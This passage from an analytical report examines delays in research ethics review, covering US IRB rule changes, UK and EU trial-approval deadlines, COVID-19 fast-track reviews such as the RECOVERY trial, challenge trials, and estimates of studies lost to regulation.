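| Studies needing continuing review, share of those audited | 83.2% | 85.2% | 46.9% |
| Missing consent forms, per 10,000 audited | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Missing privacy authorizations, per 10,000 required | 56 | 66 | 85 |
| Serious unexpected harms from research, per 10,000 studies audited | 39 | 109 | 78 |

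The new rules probably caused the large changes in the shares of exempt studies and continuing reviews, which had been stable before 2019. If the audited studies are typical, about 5,000 fewer studies a year need renewal in the veterans' system alone. "That saves researchers and IRBs a lot of time," Tsan told Kusterbeck.

Most of that saving is in working time, because research normally continues while a renewal is pending. The saving in calendar time is probably small. Based on median waits at UNC, a study that becomes exempt instead of expedited might start nine days sooner there, but at Boston University it would probably start no sooner. The revised rules don't entitle researchers to declare their own studies exempt, and many institutions still require them to apply and wait for a decision.

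Tsan concluded that the revision had made participants less safe, because missing consent forms, missing privacy authorizations and work during lapses in approval all became more common. The timing doesn't support that conclusion well. Most of the rise in missing consent forms had happened by 2018, before the new rules applied. The lapses numbered three in 2018 and two in 2024, out of more than a thousand studies each year. Missing privacy authorizations rose more after the change than before it, but they peaked in 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting hospitals. Serious harms showed no significant trend. Without a control group, the comparison can't rule out a small loss of protection, but the evidence that the new rules reduced paperwork is much stronger.

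## Legal deadlines for ethics review in the UK and the EU

UK and EU laws set deadlines for ethics review, but only for trials of medicines, not for surveys or trials of surgical techniques. US federal rules don't set a deadline for ethics boards.

Researchers can wait more than 60 days for an answer under a 60-day limit. The wait also depends on when the clock starts, whether it stops while the researcher answers questions, and what happens if the reviewer misses the deadline. Suppose a researcher needs 15 days to complete an application that the committee has sent back. The committee asks questions 30 days later, waits 40 days for the answers, and approves the trial 20 days after that. The researcher has waited 105 days, but only 50 of those days count toward the limit if the clock starts with a complete application and stops for questions.

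### The UK's 60-day limit

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* required a drug trial to have a favorable opinion from an ethics committee and authorization from the medicines regulator. The lead investigator applied to one ethics committee, however many hospitals took part. Britain had single ethics review for drug trials 14 years before NIH required it in the United States.

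The ethics committee had 60 days from receiving a valid application to give its opinion. The limit was 90 days for gene therapies, certain cell therapies and products containing genetically modified organisms, or 180 if the committee consulted specialists about them. When the committee asked for more information, the clock stopped until the answer arrived, however long that took. These limits were still in the amended version of *The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) Regulations 2004* when new rules replaced that version in April 2026.

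An ethics committee that missed its deadline could still hold up a trial, because no trial could start without a favorable opinion. The regulator had 30 days, and under the original 2004 text its silence counted as authorization for trials of most ordinary medicines (tacit approval), so it couldn't delay a routine trial for long. Gene therapies and many biological products always needed written authorization.

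### Combined review since April 2026

*The Medicines for Human Use (Clinical Trials) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* took effect on April 28, 2026. A trial's sponsor (the company or institution responsible for it) now normally sends one application to both the regulator and the ethics committee. The UK government's announcement, *Clinical trials regulations signed into law*, describes this as embedding "Combined Review" in law.

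The two bodies have 7 days to check that the application is valid and another 30 to decide. If they don't approve the trial, they have to tell the sponsor what further information they need. The sponsor has 60 days to reply, and the reviewers then have 10 days to decide. A second refusal ends the application. The sponsor should therefore get an answer within 37 days if the reviewers need no further information, and within 107 if they do, unless they extend the sponsor's 60 days.

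The new limits are shorter than the old one but less strict. In 2004 the law required an opinion within 60 days, but reviewers now have to "take all reasonable steps" to meet their deadlines. Silence no longer counts as approval from either body. The reviewers can also add 90 days to the first deadline by consulting an expert committee whenever they think it appropriate. Consulting again in the second round adds 30 days, or 60 for gene and cell therapies. An ordinary drug trial could wait 227 days without anyone missing a deadline.

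Some of the time saved could come from reducing the regulator's work. The regulator may authorize certain lower-risk trials based on the sponsor's statement that they qualify, such as a trial in adults of a medicine already licensed in the UK and used as the license allows. The ethics committee must still consider every application at a full meeting of at least five members, so its review will probably determine how long approval of these trials takes.

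### The EU clock, stage by stage

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), has applied since January 2022. A sponsor submits one application through an online portal to every country where the trial will run. One of these countries, the "reporting member state", leads the review. The basic limits are:

| Stage | Days without questions | Extra days for questions |
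|---|---|---|
| Validation: is the application complete? | 10 | 15 (10 for the sponsor, 5 for the state) |
| Assessment | 45 | 31 (12 for the sponsor, 19 for the states) |
| Decision by each country | 5 | None |
| Total | 60 | 46, making 106 |

The two parts of the assessment run at the same time. Part I covers the trial's benefits, risks, scientific design and manufacturing. For a trial in several countries, the reporting state has 26 days to draft it, the other states have the next 12 to comment, and the reporting state then has 7 to finish it. In Part II, each country checks matters such as consent, recruitment and payment for its own territory. National law determines which of these questions the ethics committee handles, but the committee has to work within the EU's timetable. For gene and cell therapies and some other biotechnology products, the reporting state can add 50 days to consult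 experts, which raises the maximum to 156 days.

When reviewers ask the sponsor a question, the EU regulation extends the review deadline by a fixed number of days rather than stopping the clock. The application lapses if the sponsor doesn't answer within 12 days, or within a shorter period set by the state. If the question concerned Part I, the application lapses in every country. This keeps reviews on schedule but disadvantages sponsors that need more time, perhaps to collect data or ask several laboratories.

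The EU has tacit approval at two points. If the reporting state doesn't respond at validation, the application counts as complete. If a country doesn't announce its decision on time, the conclusion on Part I becomes its decision, so silence means approval only if the reporting state has already found the trial acceptable. If that state is late with Part I, the longest stage, the other countries have no conclusion to default to, and the sponsor has to keep waiting.

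Tacit approval also skips Part II, which contains many of the questions an ethics committee cares about most. A country must refuse a trial if it finds the consent arrangements inadequate, or if an ethics committee whose opinion covers the whole country rejects it. Under a literal reading of the rule, however, a country that concluded it had to refuse but missed its five-day deadline would have authorized the trial. Countries therefore have a strong reason to announce their decisions on time, even refusals.

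A sponsor that wants to add a country later can apply there only after the initial decision, and the new country then has 52 days to decide. The sponsor can avoid some of this wait by getting Part I assessed first and submitting the national parts within two years.

### How long EU approval takes, and the plan to shorten it

*The EU Biotech Act*, published by Precision for Medicine, a company that sells services to trial sponsors, puts the average approval time for multinational trials at 113 days. That is longer than the 106-day maximum for ordinary trials, but some of the trials may have had the 50-day extension, so the average doesn't show whether or how often countries miss their deadlines. It does suggest that most applications get questions and that reviewers use most of the time they have.

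An official comparison published by the Council of the EU gives review times of 15 weeks for the EU and between 4 and 12 weeks for six other countries, including the UK, the United States and China. It includes a warning that the figures are not directly comparable. Fifteen weeks is one day short of the EU's legal maximum of 106 days, so the EU figure appears to be that limit rather than a measured time. If the other figures are typical times, the comparison exaggerates the gap.

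Precision for Medicine also reports that Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22% in 2013 to 12% in 2023, while China's rose from 5% to 18%. This is weak evidence against the current deadlines, because they took effect only in 2022 and because China's growth would have reduced Europe's share even if Europe had run as many trials as before.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would shorten the limits. The Council of the EU's *Consolidated version of proposed amendments to the Biotech Act (Regulation)* (2026) allows 42 days from submission for validation and assessment, 28 more for questions and 5 for the decision. Here are the limits for an ordinary drug trial if everyone uses all the time allowed and the reviewers don't consult outside experts:

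| System | Total without questions | Total with questions | Reviewers' share | Sponsor's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK since April 2026 | 37 | 107 | 47 | 60 |
| EU now | 60 | 106 | 84 | 22 |
| EU proposal | 47 | 75 | 54 | 21 |

The UK and the EU now have almost the same maximum review time, but most of the UK period is time allowed for the sponsor to answer the reviewers. A sponsor that answered within 12 days, as the EU requires, would have a UK decision within 59 days.

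The EU proposal would also start the assessment clock when the sponsor submits an application, rather than after validation, as happens now. Missing documents would then reduce the time reviewers have for assessment. Validation could take up to 21 days if the sponsor had to fix something, which would leave the reporting state just 7 of its 28 days to draft Part I. This would give reviewers a reason to be less forgiving of incomplete applications.

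The proposal would also cut some of the review work. Trials that use licensed medicines as licensed, with minimal added risk, would need only an ethics review for Part I. Countries could rely on the reporting state's ethics committee for the common elements of Part II.

Member states were due to discuss these changes on July 9 and 10, according to an agenda from the Council of the EU (2026), and the Act was still a proposal in late November. EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, wants larger cuts to approval times, according to RAPS's *EFPIA pushes for shorter trial approval times in EU Biotech Act*. A pilot called FAST-EU is testing faster timelines. ACT EU (2026), an EU program to improve clinical trials, lists a €4.7 million project for national authorities that will take over the pilot.

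### Meeting a deadline on paper

A clock stop is the simplest way for a committee to be on time while the researcher waits. A 60-day clock that stopped for questions would have recorded the typical Dutch study from 2019 as ten days early, although it took 98 days, because committees had it for only 50. That is fair to the committee if the questions were necessary, but the clock doesn't distinguish a serious safety question from a request to reword a leaflet. (The 90-day US target for reviewing pathogen research may have the same gap.)

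The UK's new rules limit the sponsor's time, but they let reviewers meet their 30-day deadline by refusing an application and sending a list of questions. Reviewers could therefore answer every application on time without approving a single trial within 30 days. They get another 10 days once the sponsor replies.

Sending applications back early can also lengthen a sponsor's wait without any missed deadline. Under the UK's 2004 regulations, the 60-day clock started only when the committee received a valid application, and checking validity had no deadline of its own. A committee could therefore return a flawed form without using any of its 60 days. The UK's 7-day limit and the EU's 10-day limit on validity checks largely close that gap. But an EU sponsor that can't answer a question in 12 days may prefer to withdraw the application and submit it again, and the regulation treats the resubmission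 as a new trial. The sponsor waits through both attempts, while the official record could show two cases with no missed deadline.

Strict limits may also produce worse questions. In the EU, nobody can ask about Part I once the reporting state has finished assessing it, so careful reviewers have a reason to raise every concern in one round, however minor. The sponsor then has 12 days to answer them all. In the UK, the clock starts later if the sponsor skips the next available committee meeting, because it then starts seven days before the meeting the sponsor picks. This is reasonable if the sponsor wanted the later date, but less so if a busy office suggested it.

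The legal texts allow all of this but do not show how often it happens. The best measure of delay would be the total time from a trial's first submission to its final approval, including every clock stop and resubmission. A high share of on-time decisions could mean that review is fast or that the clock excludes most of the wait.

### Hospital permissions

The UK's 2004 regulations required only an ethics opinion and the regulator's authorization, so their time limits didn't apply to the permission researchers also needed from each hospital. A trial at 20 hospitals needed one ethics opinion but up to 20 local permissions. In 2011 the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British body of leading medical researchers, reviewed the rules for health research and found that getting permission from one hospital after another was the main problem.

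The 2004 regulations required the ethics committee to consider the suitability of the investigator and staff, the quality of the facilities, and parts of the agreement between the sponsor and the hospital. A hospital would want to check the same things before letting a trial start. The 2026 rules no longer require the committee to consider them, though it may still raise them. This should shorten the ethics review a little, but the hospital's own checks remain.

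The government created the Health Research Authority later in 2011, and since 2016 it has carried out the legal and governance checks once for all hospitals in England. Each hospital still has to confirm that it can run the study. In the 2021 survey by Snooks and colleagues, about two-thirds of the complaints about lengthy processes still concerned governance and data rules, not ethics review. Not all the respondents were running drug trials, but their answers suggest that centralizing the checks had not solved the problem.

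The EU may also shorten its deadlines. Quotidiano Sanità's *Sperimentazioni cliniche. Con il Biotech Act autorizzazioni in 75 giorni* (2026) reports a study by the consultancy Copenhagen Economics for the pharmaceutical industry group EFPIA, which found that the proposed limits would make EU approval times competitive with those of the United States and China. Redacción Médica's *La industria farmacéutica ve en la Ley de Biotecnología una palanca* (2026), which appears to describe the same study, adds a warning about slow trial start-up in hospitals. EFPIA has been campaigning for shorter deadlines, so it had little reason to understate their benefits.

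The proposal would cut the EU maximum by 31 days, or 2.8% of a three-year trial. A sponsor would save all 31 days if its hospitals began their contracts and checks only after approval, but none if that work ran alongside the review and outlasted it. A review lasting the full 106 days would be less than a seventh of the 784 days the stroke trial cited by Pearce typically needed to open a site. Both the UK and the EU cancel an approval if the trial recruits nobody within two years, unless the sponsor gets an extension. Lawmakers evidently expected some approved trials to take a very long time to start.

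## Fast-track ethics review during COVID-19

British ethics committees normally had up to 60 days to review a drug trial. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, they reviewed most studies of the disease within three days. Committees elsewhere also sped up, though usually by less. The pandemic therefore allows some of the best before-and-after comparisons of review times, but a lot besides the review procedure changed in those months.

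### How committees saved time

Committees probably saved the most time by not waiting for their next scheduled meeting. According to *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*, at least 16 of the 18 Dutch committees set up a fast track. Seven formed special subcommittees, some of which met as soon as one or two protocols arrived. Members were easy to gather because they were at home and could meet by video. Most committees also began reviewing applications once they had the protocol and drug information, and let researchers send the rest before final approval.

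In the UK, the Health Research Authority asked its unpaid committee members to join ad hoc committees at short notice. It sorted studies by urgency, according to its *Fast-track review service helps COVID-19 research deliver results quickly* (2020). The chief medical officer marked about 10% as urgent, and reviewers finished those within 24 hours, another 60% within 72 hours, and the rest within a week. The medicines regulator had its own fast track and by July 2 had authorized 61 COVID-19 trials in an average of nine days each, according to a ministerial answer published by Parallel Parliament.

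American ethics boards mostly changed the order in which they reviewed protocols. Taylor, Serpico and colleagues (2021) surveyed 14 institutions for *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research*. Nine put COVID-19 protocols ahead of all others, and six held extra meetings. Ten added a staff check before board review, which presumably saved time later by catching missing paperwork.

Ireland's health minister appointed a temporary national committee of 19 members to review COVID-19 research, according to *Implementing a National Approach to Research Ethics Review during a Pandemic*. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* describes a Kenyan research program that tried sending one protocol to several committees at the same time.

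### How much faster review became

| Measure, in days | COVID-19 studies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| UK, average time to approval | 7 | About 70, implied by the claimed 90% cut |
| Netherlands, median time to decision | 10.5 | 98 in 2019 |
| US, mean for full-board review | 15.8 | 40.3 |
| US, mean for expedited review | 15.4 | 20.1 |
| US, mean for exempt studies | 10.8 | 11.7 |

The UK comparison is the least certain. The Health Research Authority's *Strategic performance report 2020/1* (2021) gives a median of 31 days for ethics review of ordinary drug trials in November 2020, less than half the 70 days that the 90% cut implies. The 70 days seem to cover the whole approval process, so the two figures probably measure different things. Review clearly became much faster, but the 90% figure depends on the baseline.

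The Dutch figure for COVID-19 comes from only 28 studies. Median committee time fell by 42 days, to 8 days, while total review time fell by 87.5 days. About half of the reduction therefore came from time the committees did not control, mostly the time researchers took to answer questions. Researchers had an unusual reason to hurry, because they expected to run out of patients as infections fell.

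The American baseline comes from an earlier survey of 55 IRB directors, so the two columns describe different boards. The institutions in the pandemic study also belonged to a group that works on improving ethics review, and may be better run than most. Full-board review became about 60% faster, while the time for exempt studies hardly changed. That pattern is still plausible, because studies that don't need a board meeting have less waiting to remove.

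The evidence from China comes mainly from one hospital. According to the Dutch study, the ethics committee of Henan Provincial People's Hospital reached a first decision on COVID-19 studies within a few days on average. The Dutch figure of 10.5 days is the time to final approval, so the two aren't directly comparable.

Smaller review systems sped up less. At one Kyrgyz committee, the median expedited review time fell from 15.5 to 9.5 working days, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies* reports that Kenyan committees reviewed protocols faster than before the pandemic but generally missed their own targets.

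REMAP-CAP, a trial of treatments for patients in intensive care, got approval in the UK about as fast as any trial did, but approval took a mean of about three months across EU countries, according to *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*. The trial and the emergency were the same, so urgency alone can't explain why the UK was faster, and national arrangements must have mattered a great deal.

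### The nine days of the RECOVERY trial

RECOVERY is a British trial that compares treatments with usual care in hospital patients. In June 2020 it found that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths among COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen. The trial enrolled its first patient nine days after its protocol was drafted, and people often cite this as proof of how fast review can be.

Most of the dates below come from *Witness Statement of Professor Sir Peter Horby* (2024), by one of the RECOVERY trial's two leaders. The submission date comes from *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* (Sandercock, Darbyshire and colleagues, 2022), by members of the committee that monitored the trial's data.

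| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| February 13 | Deadline for funding applications; Horby applies to run a trial in China |
| March 5 | The funder agrees but asks him to consider moving the trial to the UK or EU |
| March 6 | Martin Landray, the other leader, has a first draft of a new protocol |
| March 10 | England's chief medical officer endorses the plan |
| March 13 | The team submits the protocol for ethics and regulatory approval |
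| About March 17 | The reviewers approve it |
| March 19 | The first patient joins |

The approval date is inferred from *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, which counts seven days from the final protocol to approval and two more to the first patient. If that date is right, review took about four of the nine days, including a weekend. The team spent the first three days finishing the protocol and the last two opening the trial. It also overlapped steps that usually come in sequence. For example, it submitted the protocol a day before the £2.1 million grant was officially confirmed.

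Other accounts measure the time differently. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* counts the nine days from submission, which doesn't fit the monitoring committee's dates. *The RECOVERY trial*, by UKRI, one of the trial's funders, says the trial was running within six weeks of funding.

RECOVERY was also easy to review, and one ethics approval covered every hospital. Its first treatments were existing drugs with known side effects, and it asked hospital staff to do very little. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this design to a large heart attack trial from the 1980s. After the 2009 flu pandemic, the UK had also commissioned eight "hibernated" studies for use in the next one, and one of them informed RECOVERY, according to the RECOVERY trial's account of the official inquiry's findings.

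Fast review still mattered. If the ethics committee had taken 31 days, the November median for ordinary drug trials, the first patient would have joined around April 15 instead of March 19. Recruitment passed 400 patients a day in April and fell quickly after the first eight to ten weeks. With a 27-day delay, the trial would have missed many of those patients, so its results might have come much more than 27 days later.

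Slow supply later delayed the same trial's test of molnupiravir, an antiviral drug, despite fast review. Horby and Landray began asking for the drug in October 2021. An expert panel recommended it on December 13, and the ethics and regulatory bodies had approved the change by December 20. But the health department didn't agree to supply the drug until January 18, and the first patient joined the comparison on January 24. Review took at most 7 of the 42 days between the recommendation and the first patient joining. The comparison ended with 923 patients, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

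### Could ordinary review always be this fast?

Committees could keep some of the changes with little downside. They don't need an emergency to hold video meetings, accept electronic signatures, start reviews before the last document arrives, or work at the same time as the regulator.

Giving some studies priority speeds them up by making others wait. The Health Research Authority had spare capacity in 2020 partly because applications for other research fell by 30%. Dutch hospitals put much of their regular research on hold, and the American institutions generally paused in-person studies that weren't about COVID-19. Reviewers also worked weekends, which volunteers may not do every month for a routine trial.

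In January 2021 Britain's innovation minister, Bethell (2021), announced a three-month pilot of fast-track review for some trials not related to COVID-19, including those testing a treatment in people for the first time. The pilot aimed to cut the 60-day limit by 75%, to 15 days. The Health Research Authority later extended the service but described it as 50% faster. If that also refers to the 60-day limit, it means about 30 days, roughly the median review time for ordinary drug trials two months before the pilot. If it refers to actual review times, reviews did get faster, but by much less than for COVID-19 studies.

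The authority had reviewed about 700 COVID-19 studies in a year, half of them within 36 hours, when it told The BMJ that it wanted to keep its fast methods "in peacetime" (*Fast track research approval “here to stay,” says regulator*). But by January 2022 the fast track accepted only certain kinds of COVID-19 study that would publish results within a year, according to the Health Research Authority's *Fast track review guidance for COVID-19 studies* (2022). The more lasting change is the combined application to the regulator and ethics committee, which became the legal norm in April 2026.

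Horby's evidence suggests the wider gains faded. He told the inquiry in November 2024 that the UK should investigate why its trials start so slowly. Funders had also effectively closed the trial platforms built during the pandemic and asked RECOVERY to return money it hadn't spent.

### Whether faster review was worse review

In a Dutch survey, 19 of 21 ethics committee representatives said their fast-track reviews were as good as ordinary ones, but only 13 said they had been as strict as usual, and four said they had been less strict. They were also judging their own work. The decisions are somewhat better evidence, because committees rejected two of the 28 COVID-19 studies and none of the 443 ordinary studies from 2019. Two rejections are too few to show that the fast track was stricter, but they show that approval wasn't automatic.

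Taylor and colleagues read letters and other documents for 194 American protocols. Boards had sent plain approvals for 150. Among the other 44 protocols, 42 had routine faults such as missing attachments, and 15 raised at least one general ethical concern, such as risk or privacy. The study had no sample from before the pandemic, so it can't show whether boards normally find more. Neither study followed the research afterwards to see whether participants had misunderstood the consent form or researchers had to correct a protocol that reviewers had passed too quickly.

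Some of the scrutiny of the RECOVERY trial moved to after it had started. Its data monitoring committee first met 12 days after the first patient joined, when the trial had 151 patients, and then met every two weeks until the end of July. The committee saw results that the trial's leaders couldn't see and could recommend stopping a treatment. The regulator's requests led to two emergency meetings. Such monitoring partly substitutes for long review, but most small studies couldn't afford it.

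The clearest failure was the number of weak trials. Nicholas White, a clinical researcher, wrote in an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that researchers had set up hundreds of small trials worldwide by October 2020 and that very few gave meaningful results. RECOVERY's leaders calculated that they needed 2,000 patients on each drug and 4,000 on usual care to reliably detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths. A trial with a hundred patients had almost no chance of detecting an effect of that size.

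Slower review probably wouldn't have prevented this. A committee that judges one protocol at a time may find a study harmless without knowing that dozens of others need the same patients. Dutch reviewers said the lack of an overview was a weakness of their fast track. The UK handled this problem through a separate system, which gave priority status to only 101 of 1,600 applications. Even so, White thought that only a few of the 101 had produced valuable results.

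Fast-tracking COVID-19 studies slowed some other research. Five of the 21 Dutch representatives said it had delayed other reviews. Reviews of changes to existing studies were delayed most, though many of those studies were on hold anyway. At the Kyrgyz committee, the median time for regular reviews rose from 9.5 to 11 working days. *Carrying Out Rapid Qualitative Research During a Pandemic* reports that a change in a university committee's priorities significantly delayed one of the researchers' surveys. These delays look small next to the time saved on COVID-19 studies, but nobody seems to have calculated their total.

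### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers instead of waiting for enough participants to catch the disease naturally, as they do in an ordinary vaccine trial. They therefore need far fewer people and get an answer sooner. Campaigners called for COVID-19 challenge trials early in 2020. British researchers ran the first one, but they didn't infect their first volunteers until March 2021, three months after the UK began vaccinating the public.

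According to an essay in UnHerd, this caution led to avoidable deaths. Moderna had a vaccine candidate in January 2020, and about a hundred doses would have been enough for a challenge trial, which could have shown by February or March whether it worked. US regulators authorized the vaccine in December. The pandemic killed about 28,000 people a day on average, by the essay's estimate, so ending it one day sooner could have saved thousands. The volunteers would have been willing, and the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell asks why the default should be to ban "heroic acts of immense social value".

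The proposed timetable is too optimistic. Researchers first need a batch of virus that is safe to give to people and a dose that infects them without making them seriously ill. The British team had to establish both before it could test any vaccine. Factories would also have needed months to make enough doses, as the essay concedes. The gain would probably have been weeks or a few months, which would still have saved many lives if supply had kept up.

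There were serious reasons for caution about challenge studies. Early in 2020 doctors had no treatment known to reduce deaths and couldn't know the long-term effects of infection. Safety also required young, healthy volunteers, whose results might not have applied to the older people most likely to die. *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* (Bull, Jamrozik and colleagues, September 2020) called for systematic evaluation of the risks and warned that the evidence was changing quickly and sometimes disputed.

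Another valid objection is that a hundred volunteers are too few to reveal uncommon side effects, though ordinary trials are also too small to reveal very rare ones. Six of the first 6.8 million Americans to get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine developed an unusual blood clot, a rate too low for any trial of practical size to detect.

It's hard to say how much of the delay ethics committees caused. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article 'changes in memory and cognition'*, explain that the team behind the British challenge trial followed a World Health Organization ethical framework, published its assessment of the risks and consulted the public extensively before the study began. A committee's turnaround time would not include most of that work. Some prominent bioethicists supported challenge trials, including Peter Singer and Nir Eyal, who sat on the board of 1DaySooner,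 a group that campaigned for them. Chappell blames a bias toward the status quo, which makes acting feel riskier than waiting even when waiting is plainly dangerous.

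## Hidden costs, including studies never proposed

No committee's turnaround figures include the challenge trials that nobody ran in 2020. A board's log starts when an application arrives, so it omits studies that researchers dropped before applying. A narrowed study can also look like a success in the log. Troy Sutton's bird flu project eventually received an NIH grant, but he never got to test whether the mutations help the virus spread.

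Most research on ethics boards also misses studies that were never proposed. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* covers 198 papers, of which 147 looked at administrative processes and only 37 explored researchers' views. Finding the missing studies requires asking the people who might have run them, or estimating how much research there would have been without pre-approval.

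### Asking researchers what they gave up

In 2016 the University of Wisconsin–Madison surveyed researchers about its institutional review boards (IRBs). Almost half of the 562 respondents in the final sample said they had given up or almost given up on a project out of frustration with the process. That figure combines people who dropped a study with people who only considered it. Just under half of those invited replied, and people with a grievance were probably more likely to. If no nonrespondents had felt the same way, the share among everyone invited would be about 22%.

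There is also a bias in the other direction, because the university invited only researchers with an active protocol in the past two years. This excluded anyone who had already abandoned human-subjects research.

Since 2003, the federal Privacy Rule has required researchers to get patients' written authorization to use their medical records, or a waiver from an IRB. Roberta Ness, an epidemiologist at the University of Pittsburgh, surveyed epidemiologists about the rule in 2007. Of the 1,527 who replied, 11% said they had thought of a study but never submitted it because they expected the IRB to refuse it under the rule, according to MDedge's *HIPAA Privacy Rule May Impede Research, Fail to Protect Subjects*.

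The share of studies lost is likely to be much smaller than 11%. If each epidemiologist submitted two studies a year for four years, and those who gave up a study gave up only one, about 1.4% of the studies they thought of would be missing. Pitt Chronicle's *Pitt Survey* quotes Ness as concluding that "some possibly important studies are just not being done." The epidemiologists' answers support her claim that some studies were lost, but can't show whether those studies were important.

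Ness's invitations went to 10,347 email addresses, but many belonged to the same people, so nobody can calculate a response rate. She also counted only people who had applied to an IRB since the rule took effect. The Institute of Medicine committee that commissioned her survey reviewed it with several others in *Effect of the HIPAA Privacy Rule on Health Research*. The committee called the information from such surveys anecdotal, but gave some weight to the fact that researchers in different fields and institutions described similar problems.

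Surveys also can't show whether a board would have refused the study. A social scientist quoted in *How ethics committees and requirements are structuring health research in the Philippines* had abandoned experiments "over the mere thought that I wouldn't get approved." If the board would have approved them, they were lost only because of its reputation, but if they would have hurt people, dropping them was a benefit of review. A count of abandoned studies doesn't distinguish between these cases.

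### Output before and after a rule

Counting papers avoids relying on people's complaints, but a simple before-and-after count can be badly misleading. Dias and colleagues found that papers on anthrax and Ebola increased after the 2002 security laws, because funding surged at the same time. The count alone would suggest that the laws helped.

Research on human embryonic stem cells poses the same problem. These cells come from early embryos and can turn into any type of cell in the body. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin first isolated them in 1998. In August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that federal money could pay for research only on cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still use state or private money for new lines, but those who also had federal grants had to do that work in a separate laboratory.

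This was a condition on funding, and no board reviewed the individual studies. As with a review rule, though, measuring its effect requires estimating how much research would have happened without it. American papers on these cells increased through most of the 2000s, so a before-and-after count would show no harm, but the field was so new that it would have grown under almost any policy.

### A counterfactual for stem cell research

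In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) estimated what would have happened without the policy by comparing human embryonic stem cell research with another new field, RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. RNA interference also took off in the United States in 1998 but faced no new restrictions, and few researchers could easily switch between the two fields. They took 16 important stem cell papers from before the policy and 51 important papers on RNA interference, and counted the later papers that cited them each year through 2007, separating American papers from foreign ones.

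The estimate is a ratio of ratios. In an invented example, American scientists wrote 100 follow-on papers for every 100 foreign ones in each field before 2001. Afterwards they wrote 90 for every 100 in RNA interference and 54 for every 100 in stem cells. The fall from 100 to 90 would have happened anyway because of growth in the rest of the world. American stem cell research was therefore at 54/90, or 60%, of its expected level, a shortfall of 40%.

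The actual shortfall was 35–40% overall. It was about 59% in 2002–03 and 29% in 2004–07, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically significant. The 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. The leading universities could raise private money more easily. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute in 2004 that had received about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001.

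American output dropped by about half in 2001, but a policy announced that August can't have caused most of the drop, because Furman and colleagues put the usual gap between starting a project and publishing it at six months to a year. They attribute the early drop to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration stopped NIH from reviewing stem cell proposals. That may be right, but Britain, Israel and several Asian countries were also expanding their programs, which would have lowered the American share without any American scientist giving up a study.

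Furman and colleagues also used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, and found a significant American shortfall only in 2002–03. They distrust this comparison because scientists could switch between types of stem cell. But if Americans had switched from embryonic cells to the other types, the shortfall should have looked larger. More likely, the American share of all stem cell research was falling. The policy may have discouraged the whole area, or part of the 35–40% shortfall may have been unrelated to it.

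### Comparisons across countries

*Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) found no significant overall effect from the same policy. The study identified 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published through 2010. Authors in the United States contributed to 34% of them, the same as their share of papers on RNA interference.

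The two results conflict less than they appear to. Only 42 papers on these cells appeared in the first five years after Thomson's, so nearly all the papers in a total through 2010 came after the worst years. The mostly temporary loss that Furman and colleagues found hardly shows in that total. State governments had also replaced some of the federal money by then, providing $250 million in 2007 alone.

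The policy may still have narrowed the research that Americans did. Vakili and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Moon and Cho, which found a decline in American work on creating new cell lines, the activity the policy targeted. Such work made up less than 10% of papers in the field, so its decline would barely affect a count of all papers.

Vakili and colleagues also compared countries by how strictly they regulated the research:

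| Countries | Human embryonic stem cells | Other stem cells | RNA interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34% | 29% | 34% |
| Ten countries with strict limits, such as Germany and Japan | 11% | 28% | 25% |
| 34 countries with flexible policies | 54% | 43% | 37% |

*Share of papers, from 1998 or 1999 to 2010.*

The ten strict countries produced less than half the share of embryonic stem cell papers that their work in the other two fields would predict. If the limits caused the whole gap, they prevented 56–61% of the papers expected from these countries, and the loss lasted much longer than the American one.

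Such a comparison is biased mainly because countries don't choose their rules at random. A country whose public dislikes embryo research may pass strict laws and also have fewer scientists who want to do it. Vakili and colleagues also put each country in one category for the whole period, although some relaxed their rules.

Comparing countries can also exaggerate the loss to science as a whole. If a project moves from Boston to London, American output falls and British output rises, but the world still gets the result. Some work seems to have moved this way, since American stem cell researchers worked with coauthors in flexible countries 3.9 times as often as with those in strict ones, compared with 1.5 times in the other two fields.

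### Christie's estimate of cancer deaths

Publication counts are a poor measure of how delay harms patients. In *Adverse effects of a multicentre system for ethics approval*, Christie, Gabriel and Dear (2007) tried to count deaths instead. They surveyed the 15 Australian centers in one cancer trial. Each application took an average of 12 hours to complete, and the final reply came after an average of 70 days.

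They then extrapolated from this trial to all cancer research. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by slightly more than 1% a year, which prevented about 360 deaths. If ethics review delays that progress by two months, or a sixth of a year, about 60 more people die each year.

This assumes that every improvement depends on trials that had to wait for Australian boards. Many improvements presumably came from research abroad, or from causes such as earlier diagnosis. But the calculation also includes only one wait, and a new drug usually needs several trials in sequence, each with its own review. The 60 deaths are therefore best treated as an illustration. (Christie and colleagues named the delay DIABOLECAL, an acronym that ends in "Ethics Committee Activity Lag-time", so they were hardly neutral.)

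### The ISIS-2 calculation

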